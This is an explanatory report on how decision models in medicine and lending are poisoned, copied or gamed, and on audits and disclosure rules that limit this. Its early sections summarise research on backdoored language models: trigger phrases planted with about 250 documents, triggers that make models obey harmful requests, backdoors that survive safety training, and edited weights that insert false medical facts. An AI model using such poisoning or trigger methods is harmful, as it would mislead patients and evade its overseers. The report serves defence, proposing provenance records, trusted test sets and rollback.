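Language models learn from text on the public web, where anyone can publish. In a January 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues planted AI-written medical falsehoods in The Pile, a widely used collection of training text. When they replaced 1 million of 100 billion tokens (the word fragments a model reads), or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation, harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. The 2,000 false articles cost $5 to generate, according to a passage Tangermann quotes in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*.

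That rise is modest, and the article's headline overstates it by calling the whole model compromised. More worryingly, the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital that compared benchmark scores would not detect the poisoning. Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's output against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, reports that the check caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation, a figure that does not count false alarms.

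Measuring poisoned data as a percentage of the training text can make large models look harder to poison than they are. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They added documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers trained finished models further, this time with examples that taught them to obey harmful requests after a trigger.

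Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and many commercial models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. Teaching a current model to make a subtle medical error might take more than 250 documents.

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise the kinds of model that hospitals use. In one of their examples, 250 images make up 0.025% of an archive of a million. A radiology technician could add that many during ordinary work. But the success rates come from laboratory benchmarks, some using everyday photographs, and the paper's eight hospital scenarios are hypothetical. The evidence that such attacks are feasible is fairly strong, but it doesn't show how often anyone tries one.

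### Clean data that strengthens a poison

A hospital can't count on honest records to dilute false ones, because adding them can strengthen the false records' effect. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found this in *Homeopathic Learning*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, on 5,000 lists of numbers requested by a user called Michael. The same model had written the lists under an instruction to answer only in German. The lists contained no German words, only faint statistical traces of the instruction, and the newly trained model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists, none requested by Michael, to the training data, the resulting model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German.

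Clarke and colleagues offer a simple explanation. In the poisoned data, Michael's name and the number task always appear together, so training cannot tell which one goes with German, and it mostly links German to the task. The ordinary lists contain the task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. In their model, the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

L = 1 / (1 + c / p + c / (a + q × n))

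Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c set how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength of 0.03 on their own and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matched clean examples. With only 100 poisoned examples, the strength can't exceed about 0.06, however much clean data there is.

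The effect also appeared in a small classifier of handwritten digits. Clarke and colleagues added a white patch to 500 training images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The classifier labelled 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. When the training data also included 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, that share rose to 60.5%. The patch worked on the digits 0 to 4 in both cases, so the clean images spread the backdoor to digits that were not in the poisoned images.

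These were small models trained on specially constructed data, and Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean data made little difference. Still, a hospital cannot show that a contributor's images are safe by training a test model on them alone, because the harm may appear only after the hospital combines them with similar images from elsewhere.

### Federated training and purchased models

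In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of a shared model on its own records and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the model's internal numbers. The server averages the changes. Because the records stay in each hospital, the server can't inspect the data behind a suspicious change.

*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) considers an adversary who registers fake participants to gain influence. If ten hospitals' updates are averaged with equal weight, one dishonest hospital controls 10% of the average. By registering ten more hospitals under false names, it would control 11 of 20 updates (55%). Identity checks can prevent this, but a genuine member can still send harmful updates. Servers can discard extreme values, but *When AI Meets Wall Street* describes an attack that gets past such filters by pushing the model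 slightly in the same direction every round.

A supplier or an intruder can also alter a finished model. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1% of a model's internal numbers could insert false medical facts while largely preserving its performance on other biomedical tasks. A hospital that downloads a free model and trains it further on its own notes may not remove such tampering. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* cites research by Anthropic in which backdoors survived the usual safety training. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, further training on clean text weakened a backdoor, but slowly.

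### Undetected fraud in a lender's records

A lender's records can contain false labels even if nobody meant to affect a model. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 past applications were fraudulent and that reviewers caught 40. The other 60 are labeled honest, and a fraud detector trained on these records learns to pass similar applications. If many of the 60 used the same method, such as payslips from invented businesses, the model may learn to treat that method as a sign of honesty. Testing on held-back cases from the same records would hide the problem, because correctly flagging one of the 60 would count as a false alarm.

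For a model that predicts default, the effect depends on whether the borrowers repaid their loans. If borrowers who overstated their incomes defaulted, high declared incomes will look riskier than they are, and honest high earners may pay more. If rising house prices allowed the same borrowers to refinance and repay, the model will treat similar false profiles as safe, which may stop being true when prices fall. A model that copies past approvals is the worst choice, because it treats every successful fraud as a correct decision. The suspected fraud ring at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia would have left many such approvals in the bank's files.

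Published measurements of this effect on real loan records are hard to find. The insurance experiment is the closest evidence, but the researchers flipped labels at random, whereas the frauds that reviewers miss probably share features.

### Copying a scoring model

Other attacks extract information from the model without changing it. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* warns that outsiders may be able to reconstruct part of a private model just by submitting queries. If the model is a weighted sum of 28 features, it has 28 weights and an intercept, and an attacker can calculate all of them from 29 well-chosen cases with exact scores. An attacker who sees only "approve" or "decline" learns much less from each case, and a complex model takes many more queries. The Kenyan fraudster with 30 SIM cards did something similar by trial and error.

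A copy of a model makes gaming it easier. A dishonest broker could try thousands of versions of an application on the copy and send the lender only one that passes, so the lender would never see the failed attempts. Someone attacking a mole classifier could use a copy as the substitute model to calculate changes to a photograph that would fool the original. Limiting queries slows copying, but the limit has to apply to each person or company rather than each account, since one person can open many accounts.

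### Identifying patients in the training data

In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. Models tend to fit the cases they trained on slightly better than new ones, so an unusually confident prediction can suggest that the record was included. The attacker generally needs some of the person's data already, but can still learn something new. For example, if a model was trained only on people with HIV, learning that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

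Earlier studies were reassuring because they reported the average success of such attacks. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Privacy Risks From Medical AI*, measured the risk for each patient and found that attacks could identify some patients almost perfectly, even when the average was close to guessing. For example, a hypothetical attack that is right 99% of the time for 100 patients and 50% of the time for another 9,900 has an average success rate of 50.5%.

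The number of highly exposed patients grew substantially with model size. Patients from groups with few records in the data were at greater risk, whether the group was defined by disease, race, insurance, sex or how the scan was made. A hospital that uses a larger model to improve diagnosis may therefore expose the patients who are least represented in the data.

In a statement from the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2026), the researchers recommend assessing the risk to each patient before releasing a model and strictly controlling access to it. They also recommend differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single record has much effect on the model. Too much noise makes the model less accurate.

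### Tracing, limiting and undoing the damage

The first defence is to keep provenance records of where each training case came from, when it arrived and who has changed it since. For a purchased model, the records should cover who trained it, on what data, and every later modification. If a model reads a live table, Alparslan recommends logging the rows used for each prediction, so that deleting a false row doesn't destroy the evidence. In his experiment, checking for exact duplicates of the new case found every false copy and also flagged about 2% of ordinary cases. This check would miss a copy with one digit changed.

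Hospitals should keep this information out of the model's inputs. A template or stamp that identifies the source could become a trigger, so Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such marks before combining datasets, though they have not tested the idea. Abtahi and colleagues add that privacy laws can make it harder to search for suspicious patterns across patients and institutions, so a hospital should decide who may run such searches before it needs them.

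The next step is to limit how much any one source can contribute. This works better against broad damage than against backdoors. A 1% cap on an archive of a million images would still let one contributor add 10,000, 40 times the 250 in Abtahi and colleagues' example. Differential privacy also limits the effect of each record, but its protection weakens as the number of false records grows.

Developers also need a trusted test set that they never use for training and whose labels they have confirmed independently. A lender could use loans for which it has verified the borrower's income with the employer. Testing on this set can reveal a general loss of accuracy, and a targeted one if the set has enough cases of the affected kind. It will not reveal a backdoor unless one of the cases happens to contain the trigger.

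Abtahi and colleagues propose running a new model alongside its two previous versions and other suppliers' models, and having radiologists review the cases on which they disagree. They have not validated this method or assessed its cost. Two previous versions may also be too few to reveal gradual poisoning. *When AI Meets Wall Street* describes a simulation in which an adversary added a few false cases at each retraining. The error rate was 0.21% after five rounds, 0.73% after ten and 30% after fifteen. A developer should therefore also keep a much older version for comparison, although in this simulation even that would have shown little change in the first ten rounds.

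Finally, the developer must keep each earlier model, along with its training data, code and threshold, so that it can roll back. Because a backdoor can survive further training, the safest repair is to return to a version that predates the false records, remove those records from the training data and retrain. The developer needs provenance records to identify that version. The hospital should also log which model version read each patient's images, so that doctors can re-examine any that the poisoned version may have misread.

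## Checking inputs at the source and auditing a sample

When a lender gives declared income less weight because some applicants inflate it, the lender loses useful information about the honest ones. If the lender can check income against another record, it can keep the original weight. Checking is the better choice when a feature predicts the outcome well and is easy to fake but also easy to verify. If the feature adds little to the prediction, the lender may as well drop it.

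Suppose, with invented figures, that a check costs $20 and each false income that gets through costs the lender $25,000 on average. Checking 10,000 applications costs $200,000, so it saves money if it catches more than eight false incomes. The lender should compare the net gain from checking with the profit it would lose by giving income less weight.

### Signing a scan when the machine makes it

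A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, so a hospital that stores the hash of each new scan can later recalculate it to see whether the file has changed. This fails if an intruder can replace both the scan and the stored hash. The scanner can guard against this by adding a digital signature, which it calculates from the hash and a secret key that stays inside the machine. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that this scanner signed this exact file.

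A signature would expose invisible pixel changes and added tumours made after the scanner signed the file. It would not expose a patch on the camera lens, a photograph of a different mole or a scan filed under the wrong patient's name, because in each case the file is exactly what the machine recorded. It also would not help if malicious software inside the scanner altered the image before signing it. The hospital still has to protect the scanner and confirm who is being scanned, for example by reading the barcode on the patient's wristband.

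Calculating a signature takes very little computation. The expense comes from issuing keys to every machine, cancelling them when a machine is sold or hacked, and adapting the software that handles the images. Compressing or cropping a scan changes its hash, so the hospital has to keep the signed original or sign each processed version. Older scanners and patients' own phones may not be able to sign images. Refusing all unsigned photographs would shut out patients who send pictures from home, but a clinic could examine those patients in person instead, which would only make them wait.

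### Income from tax, payroll and bank records

A lender can similarly get an applicant's income directly from the tax office, a payroll company or the applicant's bank, with his permission. The applicant never handles the document, so he gains nothing by editing a payslip. Each source has gaps that result from how its records are produced.

| Source | What it confirms | How it can still mislead | Who may lack a usable record |
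|---|---|---|---|
| Tax office | Income declared for a past year | The applicant may have lost the job since | New arrivals, people who recently started a business |
| Payroll company | Current employer and pay | An invented business can run a real payroll | The self-employed, people paid in cash |
| Bank | Money coming into an account | Transfers from a friend can look like wages | People paid in cash or with accounts at unconnected banks |

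Self-employed applicants have the most trouble with income checks. They have no independent payroll record, their latest tax return may be more than a year old, and legitimate deductions can make their taxable income much lower than their available cash. They can also inflate their income more easily than employees, so a lender has good reason to check them. But if it declines everyone without a payroll record, it will turn away many people who would have repaid. It could instead accept two years of tax returns together with the business's bank deposits, and pay for the longer review. It should also count how many applicants fail each check and later turn out to have told the truth.

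Giving banks access to tax records raises other objections. Information Age reports that OurTop10, which ran the Australian survey on AI-made loan documents, wants the tax office to share data with banks if borrowers consent. Angel Zhong, a finance professor at RMIT University, replied that consent would not be voluntary if borrowers needed it to get a mortgage. She also warned that banks might use the data for marketing or pricing, and that a new channel for tax data would attract hackers. She prefers a "verify, don't share" system, in which the tax office confirms that a declared income roughly matches its records without sending the return.

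Such a system would need a limit on questions. If a bank could keep asking whether someone's income exceeded a given amount, ten answers would narrow an income between zero and $200,000 to a range of about $200.

### Software that looks for forged documents

Applicants without usable records still have to send documents. Lenders can scan these with software that looks for mismatched fonts, totals that don't add up and traces of editing. This software is usually another classifier, so forgers have the same reason to fool it as to fool the mortgage rule. A forger who can submit documents repeatedly, or get hold of a similar detector, can try different versions until one passes. A payslip that AI generates from scratch may contain no traces of editing, while an honest letter the applicant tidied up with AI may look suspicious.

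False alarms are a problem even before forgers adapt. Cotality's index implies 78 suspicious applications in 10,000. If all 78 contained forgeries, a detector that caught 90% of forgeries and wrongly flagged 2% of honest files would flag 70 forgers and 198 honest applicants. If forgers learned to evade it half the time, it would flag 39 forgers and the same 198 honest applicants.

A flag is therefore a reason to call the employer or request a tax record, but not to decline the loan. Brendan Thomas, who heads the financial crime agency AUSTRAC, told Information Age that the agency focuses on behaviour and signs of risk, regardless of the tools people used to make the documents. Even if a payslip is well forged, a lender can still notice that the income is implausible for the stated job.

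### How large a fine has to be

Checking every input thoroughly is often too expensive, so an organisation may check a sample and punish those it catches. Suppose that a hospital gains G from a false claim and that an auditor catches it with probability p. The hospital then repays G and pays a fine F. If making the claim takes no money or effort, the formula from the threat model shows that the fine deters a hospital that cares only about money when

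p × F ≥ (1 − p) × G

which is the same as

F ≥ G × (1 − p) / p

If G is $11,800 and p is 5%, the fine must be at least 19 times the gain, or about $224,000. These figures are illustrative. The 5% is invented, and the $11,800 is the average extra cost per additional complex case in the Blue Cross analysis, which did not establish that the claims were false.

If the hospital repays only the false claims that are caught and pays no fine, it still gains an average of $11,210 from each false claim. Repayment alone can't deter someone who cares only about money unless the audit catches every false claim or cheating itself takes effort.

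False accusations raise the fine needed, because a fine works only by making cheating riskier than honesty. If the auditor wrongly fines honest claims with probability r, honest hospitals already expect to lose r × F, and the condition becomes

F ≥ G × (1 − p) / (p − r)

The table assumes that the auditor fines an honest claim one tenth as often as a false one.

| Chance of catching a false claim | Fine needed if no honest claim is fined | Fine needed with false accusations | Honest claims fined |
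|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,168,200 | $1,298,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5% | $224,200 | $249,100 | 1 in 200 |
| 20% | $47,200 | $52,400 | 1 in 50 |
| 50% | $11,800 | $13,100 | 1 in 20 |

If the chance of fining an honest claim, r, is as high as the chance of fining a false one, p, no fine deters cheating. Even when r is a tenth of p, the auditor can fine more honest claims than false ones. If 5% of 10,000 claims are false, p is 5% and r is 0.5%, the auditor fines 25 false claims and about 48 honest ones. If the fine then stops all cheating, the only claims still fined are honest.

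Courts may also reduce very large fines, and a borrower who has only $10,000 has little more to fear from a fine of $224,000 than from one of $20,000. Raising the chance of detection is often a more realistic way to deter him.

### Checking each feature at its own rate

An organisation can set its audit rates and its decision rule together. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) analyses a lender that chooses the weight on each feature and the chance of checking it. In the paper's example, an applicant is one point short of approval. She can earn the point by raising her income or gaining a credential, or fake it by overstating her income or assets. The loan is worth 1 to her and being caught leaves her at −1, so detection lowers her payoff by 2. The expected cost of each fake is therefore its ordinary cost plus 2 times the chance of detection.

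| Way to gain the point | No checks | 5% chance of detection | 40% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise her income | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Gain a credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Overstate her income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Overstate her assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

At 5% she overstates her assets, and at 40% she gains the credential. The lender does not need to go as high as 40%, because a 15% chance of detection on income and 20% on assets would make each fake cost 0.6, the same as the credential. The lender has to check both, because she would overstate her income if it checked only assets.

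The weights determine how much an applicant saves by faking. If assets carry more weight, a smaller lie about them is enough to qualify. The lender can therefore calculate these savings for each possible rule, find the best audit rates, and choose the rule and rates with the best overall result. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that extra checks should go where they would deter the group whose gaming is most valuable to prevent, which may not be on the feature people can exaggerate most. The calculation is manageable with few features, but it becomes NP-hard when there are many features, applicants have different overlapping ways to cheat, and the lender has a fixed number of checks. This is because blocking one way to cheat achieves little while another stays open.

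Some gaming usually remains even at the best audit rate, because people differ in what they lose if caught. Suppose that faking a feature saves everyone $1,000. A 5% chance of detection deters those who would lose at least $20,000, such as a licensed broker, and a 10% chance deters those who would lose at least $10,000. Deterring people with only $2,000 to lose would take a 50% chance. At some point the extra checks cost more than the remaining gaming, so a lender that still finds some falsely reported assets has not necessarily set its audit rate too low.

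Too much checking can also reduce accuracy. In a simple version of the model, everyone unqualified games until the chance of detection is just high enough to deter them. Suppose that half of the applicants are qualified, faking costs 0.2, the loan and detection are worth the same as before, and the lender wrongly flags honest applicants a tenth as often as it catches cheats. With no checks, the lender is right about 50% of applicants. Its accuracy rises to 68% as the detection rate approaches 40%, jumps to 98% at 40%, and then falls to 95% at 100%. Gaming stops at 40%, so further checks only add false accusations. Welfare peaks at the same point under similar conditions.

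A lender and society may still disagree about how to reach that point. Applicants respond only to the detection rate multiplied by the penalty, so a lender that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers the cheaper combination of rare checks and harsh penalties. When that harm is included, more checks and milder penalties are better, and the best response in the model to more profitable cheating is to raise the detection rate and leave the penalty alone.

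These are mathematical results and simulations. They assume that applicants know the audit rates and that the chance of detection depends on which features they fake, not on how much they exaggerate. In practice, an applicant who overstates her income by 5% is probably harder to catch than one who doubles it.

### Whom to check, and in what order

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti contrast their approach with two earlier models by Andrew Estornell and colleagues, in which an organisation chooses which people to audit rather than which features. In the first, the organisation has a limited budget, corrects any false report it finds, and chooses whom to inspect so that the resulting scores are truthful. In the second, it announces audits and a fine to steer people towards real improvement. Spending part of the audit budget on subsidies for that improvement can be worthwhile.

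A lender can deter more lying with the same number of checks by choosing carefully whom to check. With 10,000 applicants and 500 thorough checks, it can check 5% of them. If only 2,000 applicants depend on an unverified figure to pass, it can check 25% of that group, and the fine needed to deter lying falls from 19 times the gain to three times. It should keep some checks for a random sample of everyone else, in case it has misjudged who gains from lying.

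When a lender runs several checks, applicants may be able to change their features between them. An applicant could use his savings to pay off a credit card before the lender checks his debts on Monday, then borrow on the card to refill his savings account before the lender checks his assets on Friday. *Testing under Strategic Manipulation* (Qiu and Shan, 2026) cites evidence that some European banks did something comparable, temporarily reducing their liquid assets before a quarterly report to make one ratio look better, then replenishing them.

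Qiu and Shan prove that a tester who must never pass anyone unqualified, and who wants to pass as many qualified people as possible, should run the tests in a known, fixed order and make them stricter than the true standard. A random order makes gaming harder, but it also makes passing harder for qualified people who fall slightly short of the stricter tests. The result assumes that the tests cannot detect manipulation. A lender that can get records for both accounts on the same date should do so, since the Monday and Friday trick would then fail.

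Harder checks at later stages can also reward honest effort. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) models people who pass through levels of rising difficulty and reward. Real improvement carries over to the next level, though it fades, while gaming has to be repeated at each level. With suitable steps between levels, people who never game can do better in the long run than people who never improve, even if each unit of improvement takes more effort than a unit of gaming. The model fits a customer whose credit limit rises over several years better than someone who applies for one mortgage.

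Cost is another reason to order the checks carefully. If a $2 payroll query settles 70% of files and a manual review costs $150, running the query first cuts the average cost per file from $150 to $47.

### Medicare Advantage audits

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs Medicare, audits the diagnoses that raise its payments to Medicare Advantage insurers. In these risk adjustment data validation audits, CMS selects a sample of members from an insurer's contract and asks for medical records that support their diagnoses. If the records don't support a diagnosis, the extra payment for it was an overpayment.

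For payments made in 2020, CMS samples 35, 50, 100 or 200 members from each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods And Instructions* (2026). It uses predictive models to identify the quarter of members across the programme whose scores are likely to fall most in an audit, and draws the samples from that group. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Doubles Down On RADV Audit Changes*, insurers have five months to send records and may submit at most two for each condition, since one valid record is enough. CMS plans to use AI to help its coders, but human coders will make any decision that could lead to an overpayment finding.

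The audits can detect diagnoses that the records do not support, but they are not designed to detect a true diagnosis that raised the payment without leading to more care. They therefore address only part of the gap in scores between private plans and traditional Medicare.

The amount the audits recover depends mainly on whether CMS extrapolates, which means applying the sample's error rate to a larger group. Suppose that 10% of a contract's 50,000 members have an unsupported diagnosis worth $3,000 each, a total of $15 million. A random sample of 200 would find about 20 of them. Without extrapolation, the insurer repays $60,000, or 0.4% of the overpayment. With extrapolation, it repays about $15 million, although sampling error means that the true figure could plausibly be between $9 million and $21 million. A sample of 35 would leave far more uncertainty. Because CMS samples high-risk members,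 it could fairly apply the result only to that group.

CMS (2023) adopted a rule that allowed extrapolation by any statistically valid method. The rule also dropped an adjustment for errors in traditional Medicare's own data, and Humana, a large insurer, sued over this. To see why the adjustment matters, suppose that traditional Medicare's records list 100 people as diabetic, but only 90 are, and each of those 90 costs an extra $3,000. The average extra cost across the 100 is $2,700, so that becomes the payment for each diagnosis. An insurer with the same mix receives $270,000, which equals the extra cost of its 90 diabetic members. If an audit removes the payments for the other ten, the insurer is $27,000 short. This argument justifies excusing an insurer's errors only up to the error rate in traditional Medicare.

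In September 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the rule. The judge held that CMS's reasons for dropping the adjustment did not follow from its original proposal, according to Crowell & Moring's *Court Vacates CMS’s 2023 Final Rule on RADV Audits* (2025). Milliman's *Federal court vacates 2023 rule CMS RADV audits* notes that the court did not decide whether it was legal to extrapolate or to drop the adjustment. The government appealed.

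In November 2026 CMS proposed much the same policy again, with extrapolation for payments from 2018 onwards and no adjustment. CMS projects that the changes could bring in an average of $9 billion for each year of payments, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). That is well below the $23.9 billion in improper Medicare Advantage payments that KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity* (2026) gives for 2026, which includes paperwork errors as well as fraud.

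Audit coverage has grown faster than recoveries. The audits for 2019 alone cover about 550 contracts, according to Groom Law Group's *Court Rules That CMS Cannot Extrapolate Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Audit Results*, and in 2025 CMS said it would audit every eligible contract each year. Legal 500's *RADV Returns To Center Stage In CMS’s CRUSH Proposed Rule* (2026) reports that by late November 2026 CMS had started audits for 2018 to 2021 and for 2023 and 2024 but had published no findings from them. CMS expected to begin issuing findings for 2018 and 2019 by the end of the year.

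The health department's inspector general audited one Humana plan and one UnitedHealthcare plan and found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*). Insurers have also paid nearly $1 billion since 2010 to settle civil lawsuits over false claims, according to Mondaq's *Medicare Advantage Under Continued Scrutiny*. Those settlements total less than 5% of the $22 billion that MedPAC expects coding differences to cost in 2026 alone, although much of the $22 billion may come from true diagnoses.

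Delay weakens the deterrent further. An insurer that repays a 2018 overpayment in 2026 has had the money for about eight years. If it could earn 5% a year and owed no interest, repaying each dollar would cost it the equivalent of 68 cents in 2018.

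## Deciding how much of the rule to reveal

An audit deters people only if they know about it, but a forger who knows which traces the software looks for can avoid leaving them. A lender therefore has to decide how much to tell applicants about its checks and about the mortgage rule itself. It could keep the rule secret, publish every weight and the threshold, or reveal only part of the rule, such as which features count.

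### How secret rules get out

The argument for keeping a rule secret is that people need to know about it to game it. An applicant who doesn't know that the lender looks at credit utilisation has no reason to lower it by asking for a higher card limit. In the Kenyan experiment, public rules designed to account for gaming still had about 9% more error than secret rules that weren't.

But every decision reveals something about the rule. A broker who submits 200 applications a year sees 200 decisions and can sell what he learns, and an outsider with more technical skill can copy the model by querying it. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions a German project that collected data from volunteers to work out the secret formula used by SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau. Secrecy may therefore keep the rule from ordinary applicants but not from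 professionals.

Keeping the rule secret also hurts honest applicants. A borrower who would pay off a credit card to qualify may not know that it would help. If his credit file contains someone else's unpaid debt, a refusal without an explanation gives him no reason to look for the mistake, and the lender loses a good customer.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the US

A US lender can't keep everything secret. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, it must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, it can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet its internal standards.

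The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency now responsible for the regulation, explains the requirements in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons a lender gives must be factors it actually scored, even if their connection with repayment is unclear. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

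One method the commentary accepts is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who barely passed. Suppose, with invented figures, that he gets 10 points for credit history against an average of 35, 20 for income against 30, and 25 for his loan-to-value ratio against 28. The lender would name credit history first and income second, because those are his largest shortfalls.

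The reason a lender gives for a refusal has to be the true one. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) discusses a bank that refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with a good income because it could not tell whether the income would continue. The bank could say that it could not determine whether the income was stable, but it should not write "insufficient income".

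These duties still apply even though the bureau has withdrawn guidance on them, because withdrawing guidance does not change the regulation. In a 2022 circular, the bureau told lenders that they must still give reasons when they use complex algorithms, according to Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*. The bureau withdrew that circular and a 2023 one on the same notices on May 12, 2025, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

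The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective July 21. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, which concern discrimination, discouraging people from applying, and special credit programmes. None removes the duty to give reasons or exempts complex models.

Enforcement is less certain. In November 2026, Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticized new AI guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. It said the guidance ignores the risk of models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). A bank that uses a complex model can easily list four plausible reasons for a rejection, but only an examiner with access to the model can tell whether they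 are the real ones.

### Explanations in the EU and in medicine

European law requires more explanation. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. She asked how the firm had reached that result, and the case went to the EU's highest court.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company must explain the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests telling her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because few people could understand it. Helbing, in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, adds that the ruling creates no general duty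 to disclose the algorithm.

A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. A lender can't avoid the duty to explain by buying its scores from another company. As cdbf.ch explains, the court had already held in a case about SCHUFA that a scoring company can itself make the automated decision.

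The EU's AI Act will add further obligations. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies. Legislators have postponed the requirements for high-risk uses of this kind until December 2027, and those for AI in medical devices until August 2028, according to the law firm Cooley.

Patients whose risk scores fall below a treatment threshold seem to have no equivalent of the US credit notice. US health plans generally have to give a reason when they refuse to pay for care, and doctors have to explain a treatment's risks before a patient consents. Neither duty clearly covers how a model calculated a score. EU patients may have the same right to an explanation as the Austrian customer, but that right mainly concerns automated decisions and may not apply if a doctor weighed the score against other evidence.

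A clinic has good reason to explain a heart-attack risk score to patients. A patient who learns that smoking raised her score can quit, and she rarely gains from misleading her own doctor. A life insurer that uses the same score has more reason to worry that applicants will use the explanation to mislead it.

### When secrecy makes a rule less accurate

Secrecy can also hurt the lender. In the earlier income example, the lender wanted to approve people who earned at least $50,000 and expected everyone to overstate their income by up to $5,000, so it set the threshold at $55,000. Suppose it keeps the threshold secret and applicants guess $54,000. Those who earn between $50,000 and $54,000 report $54,000, and those who earn between $54,000 and $55,000 tell the truth because they expect to pass. The lender declines them all, although it would have approved them if the threshold had been public.

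The applicants' $1,000 mistake therefore leads the lender to reject every good applicant across a $5,000 range of incomes. If the applicants had guessed $56,000 instead, the lender would have rejected only the good applicants who earn between $50,000 and $51,000, because they would have thought they couldn't reach the threshold.

Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting loss the price of opacity:

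price of opacity = error when people respond to their guess − error when they respond to the real rule

Keeping the rule secret provably raises the error rate if secrecy changes the result for a share of applicants more than twice the public rule's error rate. Suppose the public rule is wrong about 10% of applicants and secrecy changes the result for 25%. At most 10 of those 25 percentage points can be corrections, so at least 15 must be new mistakes, and the error rate rises by at least five points.

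The researchers also ran a simulation on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, using six features that borrowers could change. The lender used Hardt and colleagues' method, which accounts for gaming, and each simulated applicant inferred the rule from a sample of past decisions. When applicants had few examples to learn from, secrecy made the lender about nine percentage points less accurate. When they had 4,096 examples, the lender was still about four points less accurate, because many applicants changed the right features but stopped just short of the threshold.

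When applicants had few examples to learn from, the lender also turned down roughly half of the qualified applicants it would have approved under a public rule. The harm was greatest for people with few contacts to learn from. Ghalme and colleagues illustrate this with users of Prosper's social network, assuming that each could see the decisions on people up to two links away. One woman would have qualified with her true features, but nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her features and was refused too.

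These results are consistent with the Kenyan experiment, where secrecy reduced the error. Participants there had no past decisions to learn from, and the best secret rules were not made much stricter to allow for gaming. Ghalme and colleagues' lender sets a stricter rule and relies on applicants to respond correctly, so it makes more errors when they can't. Ghalme and colleagues also describe cases in which secrecy helps. Their loan simulation used Prosper's own risk ratings as the right answers, rather than actual defaults.

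### Telling applicants part of the rule

A lender can also reveal just enough of its rule to influence what applicants do. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024), applicants start with beliefs about which rules are likely. The decision maker then truthfully eliminates some of those rules, for example by saying that it ignores a certain feature, and applicants choose the response with the best expected result.

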